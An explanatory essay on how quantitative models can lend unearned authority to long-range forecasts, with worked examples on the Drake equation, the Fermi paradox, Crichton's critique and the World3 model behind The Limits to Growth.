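# Quantitative models as rhetorical scaffolding in long-range forecasts

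## What a forecasting model does, and when it only lends authority

A long-range forecast predicts events decades away, or an event that may happen only once, such as the exhaustion of a mineral or the arrival of a new kind of machine. Forecasters often attach a quantitative model, which is an equation or computer simulation that turns a set of numbers into a date, a quantity or a probability. Sometimes they used the model to reach their conclusion, but sometimes they already held it on other grounds and the model mainly makes it look more solid. It is often hard to tell which happened from the finished publication alone.

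Four well-known models raise the problem in different ways. The Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961, multiplies seven factors to estimate how many civilisations humans could detect in the Galaxy. World3 is the computer simulation behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that warned of a collapse in population and industry within a hundred years if growth continued unchanged. The biological anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra drafted in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate when somebody could afford to train an AI that transforms the economy. The AI 2027 timelines model, which the AI Futures Project released in 2025 with a scenario of the same name, estimates when an AI will match an AI company's best engineer at any coding task while working far faster and more cheaply.

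### The parts of a model

A model's parameters are the numbers that go into it, whether measured or guessed. The model structure is the set of equations and causal links that turn parameters into an output. People then draw a claim from the output. The headline claim is the version of it that spreads most widely, which is usually very short, such as a title, a date or a single figure.

A small example with invented numbers has all of these parts. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when batteries will be light enough to power a long-haul airliner. The forecaster guesses that energy per kilogram must double three times, that each doubling takes two generations of battery design, and that a generation takes five years. The structure is multiplication, and the output is 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 years. Each guess is a point estimate, a single best guess used without its range of uncertainty, so the output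 is also a single number. The headline claim is "Electric airliners in thirty years."

A more candid forecaster would replace each guess with a probability distribution, which is a range of possible values with a weight on each. Suppose the forecaster is 90% sure that each guess is right to within a factor of two. The 90% ranges are then 1.5 to 6 doublings, 1 to 4 generations per doubling, and 2.5 to 10 years per generation, with values near the middle more likely than values at the ends. The calculations below use lognormal distributions, in which a value twice the central guess is as likely as a value half of it. A Monte Carlo simulation then runs the model many times. On each run, the computer draws one value at random from each distribution and multiplies the three. The results of thousands of runs form a distribution for the forecast.

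The median of those runs is 30 years. The mode, the single most likely date, is under 18 years away, because the distribution peaks early and has a long tail of late dates. That tail raises the average to 39 years. A writer could therefore quote this simulation accurately in support of either an early date or a late one. Only about 36% of the runs land within ten years of the headline figure.

| How good the forecaster takes the guesses to be | Median | Most likely | 90% of runs fall between |
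|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (point estimates) | 30 years | – | – |
| Each right to within 10% | 30 years | 30 years | 25 and 35 years |
| Each right to within a factor of two | 30 years | 18 years | 9 and 100 years |
| As above, but one only to within a factor of four | 30 years | 10 years | 5 and 164 years |

The simulation also assumes that the errors in the three guesses are independent. If one optimistic person made all three, the errors may well be correlated, and in the extreme case the factor-of-two range widens to between about 4 and 240 years.

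Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when an input or an assumption changes. The answer runs from 15 to 60 years when the forecaster varies one guess across its factor-of-two range and holds the others fixed, but from 9 to 100 years when all three vary. For this reason, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, ask modellers to vary everything uncertain at once, including the mathematical relationships. The analysis also shows where better information would help most. In the last row of the table, that is the one poorly known factor, which accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the logarithm of the answer.

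Putting ranges on a model's parameters does not expose a mistake in its structure. If each doubling takes half as long again as the one before, the same central guesses give 10 + 15 + 22.5 = 47.5 years, and random draws within the original multiplication would not have revealed that possibility. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, describe the safety model for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in the United States. The modellers combined 286 sub-models and let the speed at which water seeps down through the rock vary between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the repository. The water must have moved at about three metres a year, through cracks in rock that the modellers had treated as uniform.

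A modeller can partly check a model's structure with a backcast, which runs the model over past years to see whether it reproduces what happened. The battery model implies a doubling every ten years, and anyone can compare that with the record. A bad miss is strong evidence against a model, but a good fit is weaker evidence than it seems if the modeller chose the parameters knowing the record. The hydrologists Hornberger and Spear warned in 1981, in a passage that Saltelli and colleagues quote, that a complex simulation has so many adjustable parts that "judicious fiddling" can make it produce almost any behaviour.

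### Rhetorical scaffolding

A model serves as rhetorical scaffolding when it makes a claim look better supported than the model's inputs and logic justify. The term describes how a model is used, so the same model can be sound in a technical appendix and scaffolding in a press release.

The finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer describes how a model can come to only lend authority to a conclusion, in a passage quoted by Foss (2014) in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*. A researcher, Q, shows that a result X follows from certain assumptions. Others cite the work as "Q shows that X", leaving out the assumptions. When a sceptic objects to them, defenders answer that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that X deserves a hearing until the data refute it, so people come to take X seriously without anyone having argued that they should.

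The Dutch government, for example, asked a public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead power lines would cause if the statistical association between the two were causal. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, against a national total of about 110. Later reviewers, whose work Saltelli and colleagues summarise, listed 35 assumptions in the calculation and ranked them by their likely influence on the result. The assumption that power lines cause leukaemia at all ranked first. The figure is a legitimate answer to the government's conditional question, but reporting that power lines cause half a case a year presents the causal link as a finding when the calculation assumed it.

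Scaffolding does not require bad faith, whereas fraud means using numbers that the author knows are misleading and intends to mislead. *When All Models Are Wrong*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes something close to fraud in the pricing models for sub-prime mortgages, which were used to conceal the risk in the loans. Scaffolding also differs from honest error. The same article recounts how the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that public debt above 90% of national output was unsafe, until researchers at the University of Massachusetts traced the finding to a coding mistake. Anyone can correct a mistake like that and check the result again, but scaffolding may contain no mathematical error to correct.

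A rough model is also not scaffolding just because it is rough. The battery forecaster who writes "three guesses multiplied together, so anywhere from nine years to a hundred" claims no more than the inputs support. The trouble starts when the forecaster leaves out that range. In their 1990 book on uncertainty in policy science, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz defined a kind of pseudo-science "where uncertainties in inputs must be suppressed lest outputs become indeterminate". In the second row of the table, the forecaster suppresses them by declaring each guess good to within 10%. This turns a useless answer into a usable one, 25 to 35 years, though the forecaster has learned nothing about batteries.

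Funtowicz and Ravetz (1994), in *The worth of a songbird*, took apart a published example, a 1991 paper by the economist William Nordhaus on what a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost the United States. A central table had eleven entries. Five were precise, to the nearest ten million dollars. Five had no number, only marks such as "?" or "small". The entry for farms ran from a loss of $10.6 billion to a gain of $9.7 billion. Nordhaus took the midpoint for farms, added the precise entries, and arrived at a loss of 0.26% of national income. With the full farm range in the sum, the total runs from a loss of about 0.7% to a gain of about 0.2%. (Funtowicz and Ravetz give a different interval, which is the farm entry alone, and they wrongly accuse Nordhaus of an addition error. Neither slip hurts their argument.)

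Nordhaus listed his oversimplifications, suggested raising the figure to about 1% to allow for what the table omits, and offered an "informed hunch" that the damage would stay below 2%. For Funtowicz and Ravetz, this candour makes the case more instructive. The policy conclusion, that there was no strong presumption of substantial damage, rested on the hunch, and the two decimal places in the table made the hunch look like a measurement. Funtowicz and Ravetz wondered whether the calculations were redundant "except for rhetorical purposes".

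### The counterfactual test

The most direct way to find out whether a model shaped a forecast is to ask whether the authors would have reached a different conclusion if the model had returned a different answer. If so, the model was part of their reasoning. If they would have published the same conclusion anyway, perhaps after adjusting the inputs or moving the model to an appendix, the conclusion came from somewhere else, and a reader should find out where.

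*The Bottom Line*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains the reasoning behind the test with a parable. One of two sealed boxes holds a diamond, and various unreliable signs, such as a blue stamp, hint at which. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with every sign that favours B. A curious inquirer first lists all the signs for both boxes, then works out an 85% probability that B holds the diamond. The two pages may look similar, but the inquirer's number would have changed if the signs had been different, whereas the arguer's conclusion depended only on which owner paid more. A buyer can therefore learn from that conclusion who bid more, but nothing about where the diamond is.

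The parable makes the order of writing look decisive, but *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply on the same forum, objects that hardly anyone reasons in the approved order. People reach a conclusion by intuition, look for an argument that supports it, then check the argument and discard what fails. This describes much good science fairly well. The test still applies, because it concerns whether the conclusion could still change, regardless of when it was first thought of. The change can also be partial. A commenter on the original essay imagines someone who pencils in 65, finds evidence that points to 45, and settles on 55.

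Nordhaus's conclusion would have been the same for any total within the table's own ranges, from a 0.7% loss to a 0.2% gain. It would probably have changed if the loss had been 10%, which Funtowicz and Ravetz say would have called for a very different emphasis. The calculation therefore mattered, since it made a very large loss in the measured sectors unlikely. Nordhaus could also have argued, as Funtowicz and Ravetz concede, that if the measurable effects are tiny, the others are unlikely to be enormous, but the table could not set the limit at 2%.

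Philosophers ask a similar question about beliefs in general. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a view on which a person believes something for a given reason if and only if they would tend to revise or abandon the belief on losing that reason. A known problem with such tests is that a person can have two sufficient reasons at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares this to a table that could stand on either its four corner legs or a fifth leg in the middle. Similarly, an author with a good model and a good independent argument would keep the conclusion if the model failed, even though the model really does support it. The reader then needs to know about both arguments, and has a complaint only if the author presented the model and left the other argument out.

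Passing the test does not show that a model is sound either. Authors can sincerely follow a calculation whose inputs are guesses, change their minds whenever the result changes, and still present it with far more confidence than the guesses allow. The test shows what the authors relied on. How much the model supports the claim depends on its parameters and structure, which have to be examined directly. *The Bottom Line* also warns that "my opponent is a clever arguer" is itself a clever argument, which can be used against any conclusion one dislikes, even though a hired arguer may be right about the box.

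### Why distant forecasts are exposed, and why forecasters want numbers

A weather forecaster can check today's model against tomorrow's weather, and can do so hundreds of times a year. A forecast for 2060 can't be checked for decades, and by then it will have had whatever influence it was going to have. In Pfleiderer's terms, a claim is innocent until proven guilty, but this one can't be tested until after the careers of everyone involved have ended. If the event can happen only once, there are also no similar cases from which to calculate a frequency, so a probability can express only somebody's degree of belief.

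Long-range forecasts also lack data. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) observed that for long-term environmental risks, the best available inputs may be guesses collected from experts, and modellers may be able to compare their outputs only with those of other untestable models. Agreement among such models is weak evidence, particularly if their builders share assumptions. Yet an equation needs a value for every term. The economist John Kay, whom Saltelli and colleagues quote, complained that the British transport ministry's method for assessing projects required a figure for average car occupancy in 2035, by time of day. Someone has to supply that number, which then looks no different from the other inputs.

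These conditions explain how a weak model can survive, but not why forecasters want one when they could simply offer their judgement. The historian Theodore Porter answered this question in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and again in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). He found that the disciplines that push for explicit quantitative rules are usually weaker, contested or politically exposed, and that they do so in response to distrust rather than, as people commonly suppose, to resemble physics. Members of a close-knit, prestigious field can rely on one another's judgement, but those who must convince strangers need something impersonal, and Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance".

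Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. From 1936 the law required the Corps to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs. Railways and electricity companies, which disliked the competition, attacked the Corps's figures before Congress. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the rival Bureau of Reclamation used different cost-benefit methods and got contradictory results, and their dispute lasted more than a decade. The agencies and their overseers responded by working out uniform rules, which limited the engineers' freedom to use their own judgement. In Porter's account, cost-benefit analysis developed because too many powerful people had stopped trusting the engineers.

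Forecasters of the far future are in a weaker position than the Corps ever was. They have no established profession behind them and few past successes to point to, and many of their readers have never heard of them. Porter's account would lead us to expect them to use equations, without intending to mislead anyone. Experiments have tested the separate question of whether equations make readers more willing to believe. Ravetz, reviewing Porter's book in *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology), drew the darker lesson that when analysts do not reveal the uncertainty in their inputs, people end up trusting numbers "just because they are numbers". But the history of the Corps also shows a benefit of calculation. Because the engineers had to calculate, their opponents could make them explain their sampling methods, traffic forecasts and interest rates, which nobody could have done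 with an expert's bare opinion.

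## The Drake equation: multiplying guesses

In 1960 Frank Drake used a radio telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, to listen for artificial signals from two nearby stars. Drake heard nothing, but the press took so much interest that the US National Academy of Sciences wanted a meeting on whether such searches could ever succeed. Drake had to supply the agenda. As Drake (2010) recalled in *The Origin of the Drake Equation*, it began as a list of things one would need to know, such as how often suitable stars form and how long civilisations stay detectable. Drake then noticed that the items on the list, multiplied together, gave the number of civilisations there were to find. On 1 November 1961 Drake wrote the result on a blackboard in front of about a dozen scientists, who spent the meeting discussing it factor by factor:

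N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that humans could detect at present. The first six factors multiplied together give the number of new detectable civilisations each year, and L is how long each one lasts on average. Multiplying that rate by L gives N, in the same way that a shop has an average of five customers inside if ten arrive every hour and stay for half an hour on average.

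In *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics*, the earth scientists Stern and Gerya (2024) attribute the 1961 values below to Drake's group.

| Factor | Meaning | 1961 value | State of knowledge now |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | New stars in the Galaxy each year | 1 | About 5 to 10 |
| f_p | Fraction of stars with planets | 0.2–0.5 | Close to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets in each system that has planets | 1–5 | Partly measured |
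| f_l | Fraction of habitable planets where life begins | 1 | Guess |
| f_i | Fraction of those where intelligence evolves | 1 | Guess |
| f_c | Fraction of those that develop detectable technology | 0.1–0.2 | Guess |
| L | Average number of years a civilisation stays detectable | 1,000–100,000,000 | Guess |

The lowest values multiply to 20 civilisations and the highest to 50 million. (Stern and Gerya print the lower figure as 200, but their inputs give 20.) L accounts for a factor of 100,000 in that range, and the other terms together account for a factor of 25.

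Accounts of the meeting differ. Drake remembered that the first six factors multiplied to about 1, so that N equalled L, but the values in the table give a product between 0.02 and 0.5. The SETI League, an organisation of people who search for such signals, reports that the participants put f_p close to 100% and n_e at about one. According to the SETI Institute, a research organisation in California, the conference never produced official estimates. The participants still seem to have understood that the uncertainty lay in L. Drake recalled that Otto Struve, the observatory's director, closed the meeting with a toast to L, hoping it would turn out to be huge.

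### What astronomers have measured since

In 1961, R was the only factor whose value was reasonably well known, according to *How My Dad's Equation Sparked the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* by Drake's daughter, the journalist Nadia Drake (2014). Astronomers didn't find the first planets outside the solar system until the 1990s, and they now know that practically every star has planets.

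Astronomers have had more trouble with n_e. NASA's Kepler telescope watched more than 150,000 stars for the slight dimming caused by a planet passing in front, mainly to count rocky planets at the right distance for liquid water. It fell just short, as Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues explain in *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (2025). Most stars like the Sun turned out to flicker more than the Sun does, so the team needed more than the planned four years of data, but a second of the wheels used to point the telescope failed in 2013. Researchers have since had to extrapolate from larger planets on shorter orbits, and their published estimates span a factor of 100. Even within *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (2026), the central estimates range from about 11% to 25% of stars, depending on the assumed width of the habitable zone and the assumed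 share of stars with unseen companions.

The other four factors are still guesses, because Earth is the only known case. Drake put f_l at 1 partly because life appeared early on Earth. But observers can only find themselves on a planet where life began, and began early enough for them to evolve, so Earth's example is weak evidence about other planets. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* lists published estimates of f_l that range from extremely small to nearly 1, and estimates for intelligence that also range from very low to very high.

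N is the product of the factors, so a tenfold error in any one of them changes N tenfold. Even if astronomers knew the first three exactly, N would span at least eight orders of magnitude if L could be anything from a hundred years to ten billion. Drake saw this from the start and said that the answer could be only as good as the least-known factor.

Drake nevertheless gave an answer, usually 10,000. In a Science News interview, *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, he gave R as 10, f_p as 0.8, n_e as 3, the next three factors as 1, and L as 10,000 years. Those values multiply to 240,000, but Drake reached 10,000 by treating the product of the first six factors as if it were still 1.

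For L, Drake imagined that 99% of civilisations are detectable for 70 years and that 1% deliberately broadcast for a billion. The average, L, is then ten million years, which would make N about ten million too. Drake found it "intuitively offensive" that one unobserved outlier should determine the result, and proposed using the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and so gives outliers less weight. Drake gave the geometric mean as 10,000 years, but for this example it is about 83, so the 10,000 must rest on other figures. The equation also requires the ordinary average, as in the shop example, where a few customers who stay all year really do fill the shop. Drake changed the method of averaging after getting ten million and kept a number that seemed plausible, so by the counterfactual test the equation did little to produce that number.

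### How point estimates hide an empty galaxy

Large values of N lead to the Fermi paradox. If the Galaxy holds thousands of civilisations, some should be far older than ours and should have spread or made themselves obvious, yet nobody has seen any. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues in 1950, "Where are they?" Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the puzzle comes from multiplying point estimates.

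They begin with a toy example. Suppose that nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises at any one star, and that each factor is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The natural point estimate for each is 0.1, and nine of these multiply to one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then be expected to contain 100 civilisations. The chance that it contains none is (1 − 10⁻⁹) raised to the power of 100 billion, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. By this calculation, an empty galaxy is practically impossible, and finding one would be a paradox.

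Sandberg and colleagues then ran a Monte Carlo simulation over the full ranges. The galaxy came out empty 21.45% of the time.

The two results differ so much because each factor can be at most twice its point estimate but can be ten or a hundred times smaller. If three of the nine are 0.02 and the rest are 0.1, the expected number of civilisations drops from 100 to 0.8. The average over all the draws is exactly 100, so the point estimates gave the correct mean. But the median is only about 9, and roughly 82% of draws fall below 100. The most likely number of civilisations is zero. The figure of 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ would be right only if the probability per star were known to be one in a billion, and the example treats that probability as uncertain.

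Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) gives a simpler example of how the mean can be large when there may well be no alien civilisations. Suppose God flips a coin and creates ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails. The mean is five billion, even though that outcome is impossible. If we find no civilisations, we learn only that the coin landed tails.

For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues used two methods. In the first, they collected dozens of published calculations, with estimates of N from 0.0003 to 100 million. They split these into their factors and recombined the factors at random, so that one author's optimistic f_l might be multiplied by another's pessimistic L. In the second, they set their own ranges: 1 to 100 for R, 0.1 to 1 for both f_p and n_e, 0.001 to 1 for f_i, 0.01 to 1 for f_c, and 100 to ten billion years for L. They treated every order of magnitude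 within a range as equally likely. N in these calculations is an expected number, so it can be less than 1. They took N below 1 to mean that we are alone in the Galaxy, and N below 10⁻¹⁰ to mean that we are alone in the observable universe.

| Calculation | Mean N | Median N | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 53 million | 100 | 30% | 10% |
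| Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |
| The same, given no signal from 1,000 stars | 2.5 million | 0.19 | 53% | 39% |
| The same, given that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy | 0.07 | 8 × 10⁻³⁵ | 99.6% | 85% |

The last two rows show how the probabilities change after accounting for the silence. Hearing no signals from a thousand stars hardly changes them, because civilisations could be common and still be absent from so small a sample. The absence of settlers changes them a great deal if one assumes that civilisations would spread. In every version, the silence lowers the estimate of f_l far more than that of L, because f_l was more uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues therefore conclude that the empty sky is poor evidence that civilisations soon destroy themselves.

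Sandberg and colleagues treated f_l differently from the other factors, modelling the origin of life as a chance event with a yearly rate per unit volume of suitable chemicals. Multiplying this rate by the volume and the time available gives the expected number of origins per planet, and f_l is the probability of at least one. Nobody knows how many chemical accidents in sequence life requires, and each extra step could make the rate many times lower, so they judged that the uncertainty covers at least 200 orders of magnitude. They represented it with a lognormal distribution whose median is one origin per planet and whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude.

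The result depends mostly on that standard deviation. It implies a 42% chance that life begins on fewer than one habitable planet in ten billion. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude, the chance would be about 2%. If life were certain to begin on every habitable planet and the other ranges were unchanged, the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy would drop from 52% to about 10%. We could not be alone in the observable universe, because the remaining factors cannot bring N below one in 100,000.

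Sandberg and colleagues are open about this dependence. They report that uncertainty in f_l gives a 41% chance of an empty Galaxy even when every other factor takes its most optimistic published value, and that raising the median of f_l by ten orders of magnitude makes little difference. Their 52% and 38% still depend on guesses about the width of a distribution, and nobody should quote them as findings. Their main argument is only that an empty sky should not surprise anyone as long as nobody can rule out that life's origin is extraordinarily rare. Reviving the paradox would take evidence from chemistry or other planets that life starts easily.

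### What happens when someone adds a factor

Stern and Gerya changed the equation to explain the same silence. They argue that complex life needs water to begin in and dry land on which to develop technology. They also argue that it evolves too slowly without plate tectonics, the movement of large pieces of a planet's crust, which builds mountains, releases nutrients and separates habitats. They therefore replaced f_i with the share of habitable planets that have both oceans and continents, multiplied by the share of those planets whose plates have moved for at least 500 million years.

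They estimated the first fraction by calculating how much surface water a planet can have without submerging its continents or exposing the undersea ridges that, they argue, stable plate tectonics depends on. Earth could have between 0.3 and 1.2 times its present ocean. Across planets of different sizes, the acceptable amount is at most a few hundredths of one per cent of the planet's mass, whereas planets may form with between 0 and 55% water. They divided the first range by the second to get a fraction between 0.0002 and 0.01. This treats every amount of water as equally likely, although simulations of planet formation gave them similar figures. They put the second fraction at no more than 0.17, because only about a third of stars have a composition that suits plate tectonics and about half of rocky planets are probably too small.

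The product is less than 0.002 and may be less than 0.00003, compared with the 1 that the 1961 group entered. This lowers the estimate for N from a range that reached 50 million to a range from under 0.006 to under 100,000. Correcting the error in their starting figure makes the lower end ten times smaller. Stern and Gerya offer this as a possible resolution of the Fermi paradox.

The geology may well be right, but the size of the drop also depends on which factors they chose to examine closely. They kept f_l at 1. By replacing f_i with their two fractions, they also assumed that every living planet with oceans, continents and long-lasting plate tectonics produces intelligent life and a civilisation. A biologist could divide that step into the origin of complex cells, of large brains and of language, give each a modest probability, and reduce N by several more orders of magnitude. A fraction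 cannot exceed 1, so adding one can only lower N or leave it unchanged. Drake's usual reply to people who proposed extra factors was that the existing ones already covered them. He was right algebraically, because dividing f_i into parts does not change its true value. But it does change people's estimates, since someone who would enter 1 for intelligence as a whole may enter one in 500 after thinking about oceans.

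### Crichton's lecture

The best-known attack on the equation is *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, a lecture the novelist Michael Crichton gave at the California Institute of Technology in January 2003. Crichton (2003) argued that none of the equation's terms can be known and most cannot even be estimated, so people fill them with guesses, which are "merely expressions of prejudice". He said the result can be anything from billions to zero, and "An expression that can mean anything means nothing." He concluded that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence is a religion. He also argued that scientists loosened their standards by letting the equation pass, which opened the way to the theory of nuclear winter, the campaign against second-hand smoke and, eventually, the belief in global warming.

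Part of the complaint is fair. Sandberg and colleagues also note that published values of N seem to depend on whether the author is an optimist or a pessimist, and Drake's guess of 10,000 gained authority from the equation beside it. But the claim that none of the terms could be known was already false in 2003, when astronomers had a fair value for R and had begun to find planets. The wide range of answers also doesn't make the equation meaningless, because that range is the reason an empty sky should not surprise anyone.

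Crichton's step from the Drake equation to nuclear winter is much weaker. In 1983 five scientists, including Richard Turco and Carl Sagan, published a study of how smoke and dust from a nuclear war would cool the planet. Crichton acknowledged that they used a computer model of the climate, but told the audience that at the heart of the work lay "another equation, never specifically expressed", and supplied one. It multiplied the number of warheads by their size, the height of detonation, the flammability of the targets and several other things, and ended in "etc". Crichton called its similarity to the Drake equation "striking", but he had written the second equation himself. It is also an implausible summary of the study, because it makes the amount of dust grow with the height of the explosion, whereas explosions at ground level raise the most.

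Crichton had better objections to the nuclear winter study, and they don't depend on the Drake equation. Nobody knew how much smoke burning cities would produce, and Sagan announced the findings in a Sunday magazine months before the scientific paper appeared.

Climate models can be checked against measurements in a way that f_l cannot. Climate modellers can run backcasts against the temperature record, and can now compare forecasts made before Crichton's lecture with more than twenty years of later measurements. Crichton said that nobody believes a weather forecast twelve hours ahead, so nobody should believe one for 2100. But a climate model forecasts long-term averages, and we can be confident that July will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any particular day.

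According to Skeptical Science's *Crichton's 'Aliens Cause Global Warming'*, critics of climate science often repeat the lecture's arguments, and The Wall Street Journal printed an excerpt after Crichton's death. Crooked Timber's *Science and pseudoscience*, a reply on an academic blog, called the reasoning specious. The counterfactual test identifies the fault more precisely. If astronomers had known all seven of Drake's factors exactly, Crichton's case against climate models would have been neither stronger nor weaker. An accusation of false quantification can therefore be rhetorical scaffolding too. Crichton used the equation to make the audience suspicious of calculation in general, and the invented formula made his comparison look more mathematical than it was.

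### Organising ignorance

Scientists who search for alien signals usually answer that critics like Crichton misunderstand the equation's purpose. The astronomer Jill Tarter calls it a wonderful way "to organize our ignorance". *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) describes it as an aid to rough estimation rather than a fundamental law like Newton's, and argues that Drake meant it as a guide, not something to solve. The astronomer Jason Wright, quoted in Nadia Drake's *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions* (2021), calls it silly to criticise the whole field through the equation, since Frank Drake never intended it to be precise.

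This defence is sound for the structure of the equation. The seven factors split a question nobody could approach into smaller ones, some of which turned out to have answers. Multiplying them showed in 1961 that L mattered more than anything astronomers were likely to measure soon. A list of topics would also have split up the question, but it would not have shown how much L mattered. The equation clearly helped people decide what to study, though that does not settle whether models this rough are generally better than none.

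The defence is only half right as history. Drake said in the anniversary interview that he created the equation to understand what governs the number of civilisations, but also "to see if I could quantify that number". By his account, the participants at Green Bank put in their best estimates on the spot. He later used N = 10,000 for practical planning. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that is one civilisation for every ten million stars, so he advised anyone designing a realistic search to plan for ten million. If N is 100, the search has to cover a billion stars, and if there is nobody else in the Galaxy, it will find nothing however many it covers.

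## World3 and The Limits to Growth: conclusions built into the structure

World3 calculates the state of the world repeatedly from 1900 to 2100, with each result feeding into the next. A reader who doubts one parameter therefore cannot redo the calculation by hand, as they could with the Drake equation, which takes one multiplication. According to Hayes (2012), the model has about 150 equations. Critics have attacked many of the numbers in them, but the main dispute is whether the model's structure determined the outcome regardless of the numbers used.

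Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), invented system dynamics, a method he used to simulate factories and cities. In June 1970 he attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials who worried about problems too large for any one government. He sketched a model of the world economy and environment on the flight home and had a prototype running within weeks. He described the second version, World2, in his 1971 book *World Dynamics*. The Volkswagen Foundation then paid for a larger project at MIT under Forrester's former student Dennis Meadows. That team built World3, and the biophysicist Donella Meadows became lead author of the book about it, *The Limits to Growth*, as MacNeil recounts in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (2025).

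### Five sectors and their feedback loops

World3 has five sectors: population, industrial capital, food production, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Population and capital drive their own growth. More people have more children, who later become parents, and factories make the machinery for more factories. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) calls this a positive feedback loop. Left alone, it produces exponential growth, or growth by a constant percentage each year. Negative feedback loops counteract change. If population grows faster than the food supply, for example, each person has less to eat, more people die, and growth slows.

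The other three sectors limit growth. Industry draws on a fixed stock of resources, and extracting each tonne takes more capital as the stock shrinks. Factories and farms release pollution, which shortens lives and cuts harvests once it builds up faster than nature can absorb it. Farmland is finite, although capital can raise its yield. To keep the model manageable, the team treated all minerals and fuels as one resource, all long-lived pollutants as one pollutant and all nations as one population.

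Many of the effects arrive late. A newborn needs about 15 years to become a parent, and some carcinogens take 20 years to cause symptoms. A population can keep growing for up to 70 years after couples start having only enough children to replace themselves.

Some of the parameters came from data. The team based the link between income and resource use on figures for steel and copper, which showed consumption rising steeply as a country industrialises and then levelling off. They had almost no data on how worldwide pollution affects life expectancy, so they used their judgement to draw a curve in which a tenfold increase in pollution does almost nothing and a hundredfold increase does great harm. They tried several other curves, found that the model's general behaviour hardly changed, and kept what they considered a conservative guess.

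### Moving one limit and meeting the next

For the standard run, the team assumed that people's values and the workings of the world economy would not change much, and that the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. Simulated population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, roughly as it did in reality, and about 95% of the resources are still in the ground in 1970. Industry then keeps growing until the good deposits run out. Extraction takes a growing share of capital, leaving less for new factories, until investment cannot replace the machinery that wears out. Industrial output falls, and the farms and hospitals that depend on it decline too. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, then falls as food and medical care run short.

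Nobody knew how large the Earth's resources were, so the team doubled them in World3. Industry grew larger, released more pollution than the environment could absorb, and still collapsed. The team then added one technology after another, with the changes taking effect in 1975.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Resources doubled | Pollution |
| Resources doubled, and each unit of output needs a quarter as much new material | Pollution |
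| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of food |
| The same, with harvests per hectare doubled | Pollution |
| As in the fourth row, with fully effective voluntary birth control | Shortage of food, a decade or two later |
| All of these together | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution, before 2100 |

The team avoided collapse only in runs where they also stopped the growth of population and capital, by setting births equal to deaths and investment equal to depreciation. The stability in these runs was therefore partly an assumption, just as growth was in the other runs.

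### Why exponential growth overshoots

Doubling the resources made so little difference because use was growing exponentially. If a stock would last *s* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate *g*, the stock lasts ln(*gs* + 1) / *g* years. Meadows and colleagues used this formula for individual minerals. Applied to World3's 250-year stock, and to stocks two, five and ten times as large, it gives the following lifetimes.

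| Stock, in years at today's rate of use | No growth | 2% growth a year | 4% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 years | 90 years | 60 years |
| 500 | 500 years | 120 years | 76 years |
| 1,250 | 1,250 years | 163 years | 98 years |
| 2,500 | 2,500 years | 197 years | 115 years |

If use grows by 4% a year, a stock ten times as large lasts less than twice as long. Cutting pollution per unit of output to a quarter also helps only temporarily, because output growing by 4% a year quadruples in about 35 years, which brings total pollution back to its starting level.

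This shows why growth reaches a limit. It goes past the limit because of delays in slowing it. If output grows by 4% a year and nothing slows it until twenty years after it crosses a safe level, it will reach 2.2 times that level. With 2% growth it would reach 1.5 times the safe level, and with 4% growth and a five-year delay, 1.2 times. The growth rate and the delay determine the size of the overshoot, but some overshoot occurs whenever both are above zero. Meadows and colleagues compare this to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed. Overshoot turns into collapse if the excess also damages whatever supports the system, as when deer overgraze their range and starve.

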